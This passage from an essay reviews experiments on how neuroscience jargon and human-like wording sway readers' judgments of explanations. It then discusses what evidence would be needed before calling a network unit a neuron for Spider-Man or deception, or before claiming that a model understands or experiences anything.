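A follow-up, *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, found that the appeal of neuroscience in explanations did not depend on the explanations being longer. In one experiment, 255 people chose between a good and a bad explanation. They generally chose the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. In another experiment, with 159 people, a plain reference to the brain had as much effect as technical terms. This finding is the most relevant to the word "neuron", which refers to the brain without explaining anything.

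Väth's team had mixed results. Over several years, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen each rated one version of the "curse of knowledge" explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but had little effect on the bad one, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. In an online study with 430 participants and 18 findings, neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise, as in 2008. But ratings varied about as much between findings as between good and bad explanations, so an experiment that uses only one finding can easily mislead.

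A meta-analysis of 60 experiments, which Väth's team cites as confirming the effect, found that it averaged 0.25 standard deviations among laypeople. The effect was 0.28 for ratings of satisfaction, quality or understanding, and 0.09 for whether people agreed with or believed the material. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.28 means that a random reader of the neuroscience version gives a higher rating than a random reader of the plain version about 58% of the time, compared with about 52.5% for an effect of 0.09 and 50% for no effect. The analysts divided the studies by question only after seeing the data, and they found signs that journals had published too few null results, so the true effects may be smaller.

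Expertise protects people mainly in their own field. The meta-analysis cites work in which scientists from other disciplines were susceptible too. This weakens the argument that the word "neuron" misleads few specialists, because a machine learning expert may know no more about concept cells than a layperson does.

In *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014), participants read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound and the neuroscience persuasive when the result matched what they already believed, and judged the same study harshly when it did not. If this carries over to claims about AI models, a comparison with brain cells will mostly impress people who already think that AI models have minds.

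In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to study why jargon can make explanations more satisfying. One circular explanation of why some candy sparks when crushed was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Adding phrases such as "charged leptons collide" raised average satisfaction with circular explanations from 2.81 to 3.49. For complete explanations, which described each step, adding jargon made no significant difference, and replacing ordinary words with jargon lowered the rating.

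Readers noticed the gap in a circular explanation, but if the explanation contained jargon, they assumed the jargon filled the gap. Invented words such as "dryholysis" had the same effect. The effect shrank when readers had to answer a follow-up question or write an explanation themselves.

"CLIP recognizes Spider-Man because it has a Spider-Man neuron" is nearly circular. It explains the network's response to Spider-Man by the response of one of its parts. Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made this kind of explanation more satisfying, though they didn't test sentences about AI. Their remedy is easy to apply here. Someone who tries to explain how the unit comes to respond to Spider-Man will soon notice how much the name leaves unexplained.

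### Tests of descriptions of AI

Experiments on AI have mostly tested human-like language in general. Inie and Druga (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, gave 954 people descriptions of fictitious systems, some with human-like language and some without. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the systems described in human-like terms. Trust seemed to depend more on the combination of the kind of product and the kind of human-like wording.

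In one experiment, 815 people read passages about language models or recommendation systems, and human-like wording made no substantial difference to how they perceived AI. A separate text about the dangers of AI did shift readers' views, so the measures could detect a change. But in an experiment on explanations that use mental verbs such as "to think", readers rated the system's awareness higher. Human-like wording may therefore change what people think is going on inside a system without changing how much they trust it.

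None of these experiments compared different wordings of the same explanation of a CLIP unit. Researchers could test this directly by calling it a "unit" for some readers and a "neuron" for others, and mentioning the Halle Berry cell to half of each group. They would mainly need to ask whether readers think the network remembers Spider-Man, understands who he is or experiences anything, since a reader can find an explanation satisfying without drawing any of these conclusions. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that "neuron" misleads people about AI is a reasonable extrapolation from a small effect in a different setting.

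### From a named unit to understanding or experience

Suppose researchers find a unit in a language model that is active when the model writes something false, and call it a deception neuron. They would still have to test whether the label holds for new texts, including those that activate the unit only weakly, because the unit may also be active for fiction, sarcasm and honest mistakes. He et al. use deception to illustrate why a system needs study at several levels.

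Researchers would also have to show that the model uses the information. Hu's team cites evidence that information about a picture's category is present across much of the human visual system, but that only part of it predicts how people sort the pictures. Similarly, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect its choice of verb. So the researchers would need to change the unit's output and see whether the model lies more or less.

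Even then, the unit might be doing something more general, such as making any invented statement more likely. He's team recommends looking for a double dissociation, a method from the study of brain damage. Removing the unit should reduce lies but leave fiction intact, and removing some other unit should do the reverse. The researchers would also have to work out how the unit connects to whatever in the model represents the truth, define what counts as lying for an AI system, and check whether the same arrangement appears in other models. According to Hu's team, separate models can follow much the same procedure with different components, in which case the unit was the wrong thing to name.

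Understanding is harder to establish because it is a property of the whole model. To show that a model understands who Spider-Man is, researchers must define what that involves, then test it with questions whose answers the model could not have memorized, such as how a particular story would go if he lost his powers halfway through. If the model passes, a Spider-Man unit may help explain how, but the unit is not evidence of understanding if the model fails.

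Claims about experience would need a different kind of evidence. Linking a concept cell to a patient's awareness depends on the patient saying what they saw, and on our already believing that patients have experiences. The cell's firing alone isn't enough, since some cells responded to pictures that patients did not consciously see. Whether a language model has experiences is itself in doubt. The model can report feelings when asked, but it learned from text in which people describe theirs, so it might produce such reports with or without having any feelings. The same training could give it a unit that responds to descriptions of happiness even if the model feels none.
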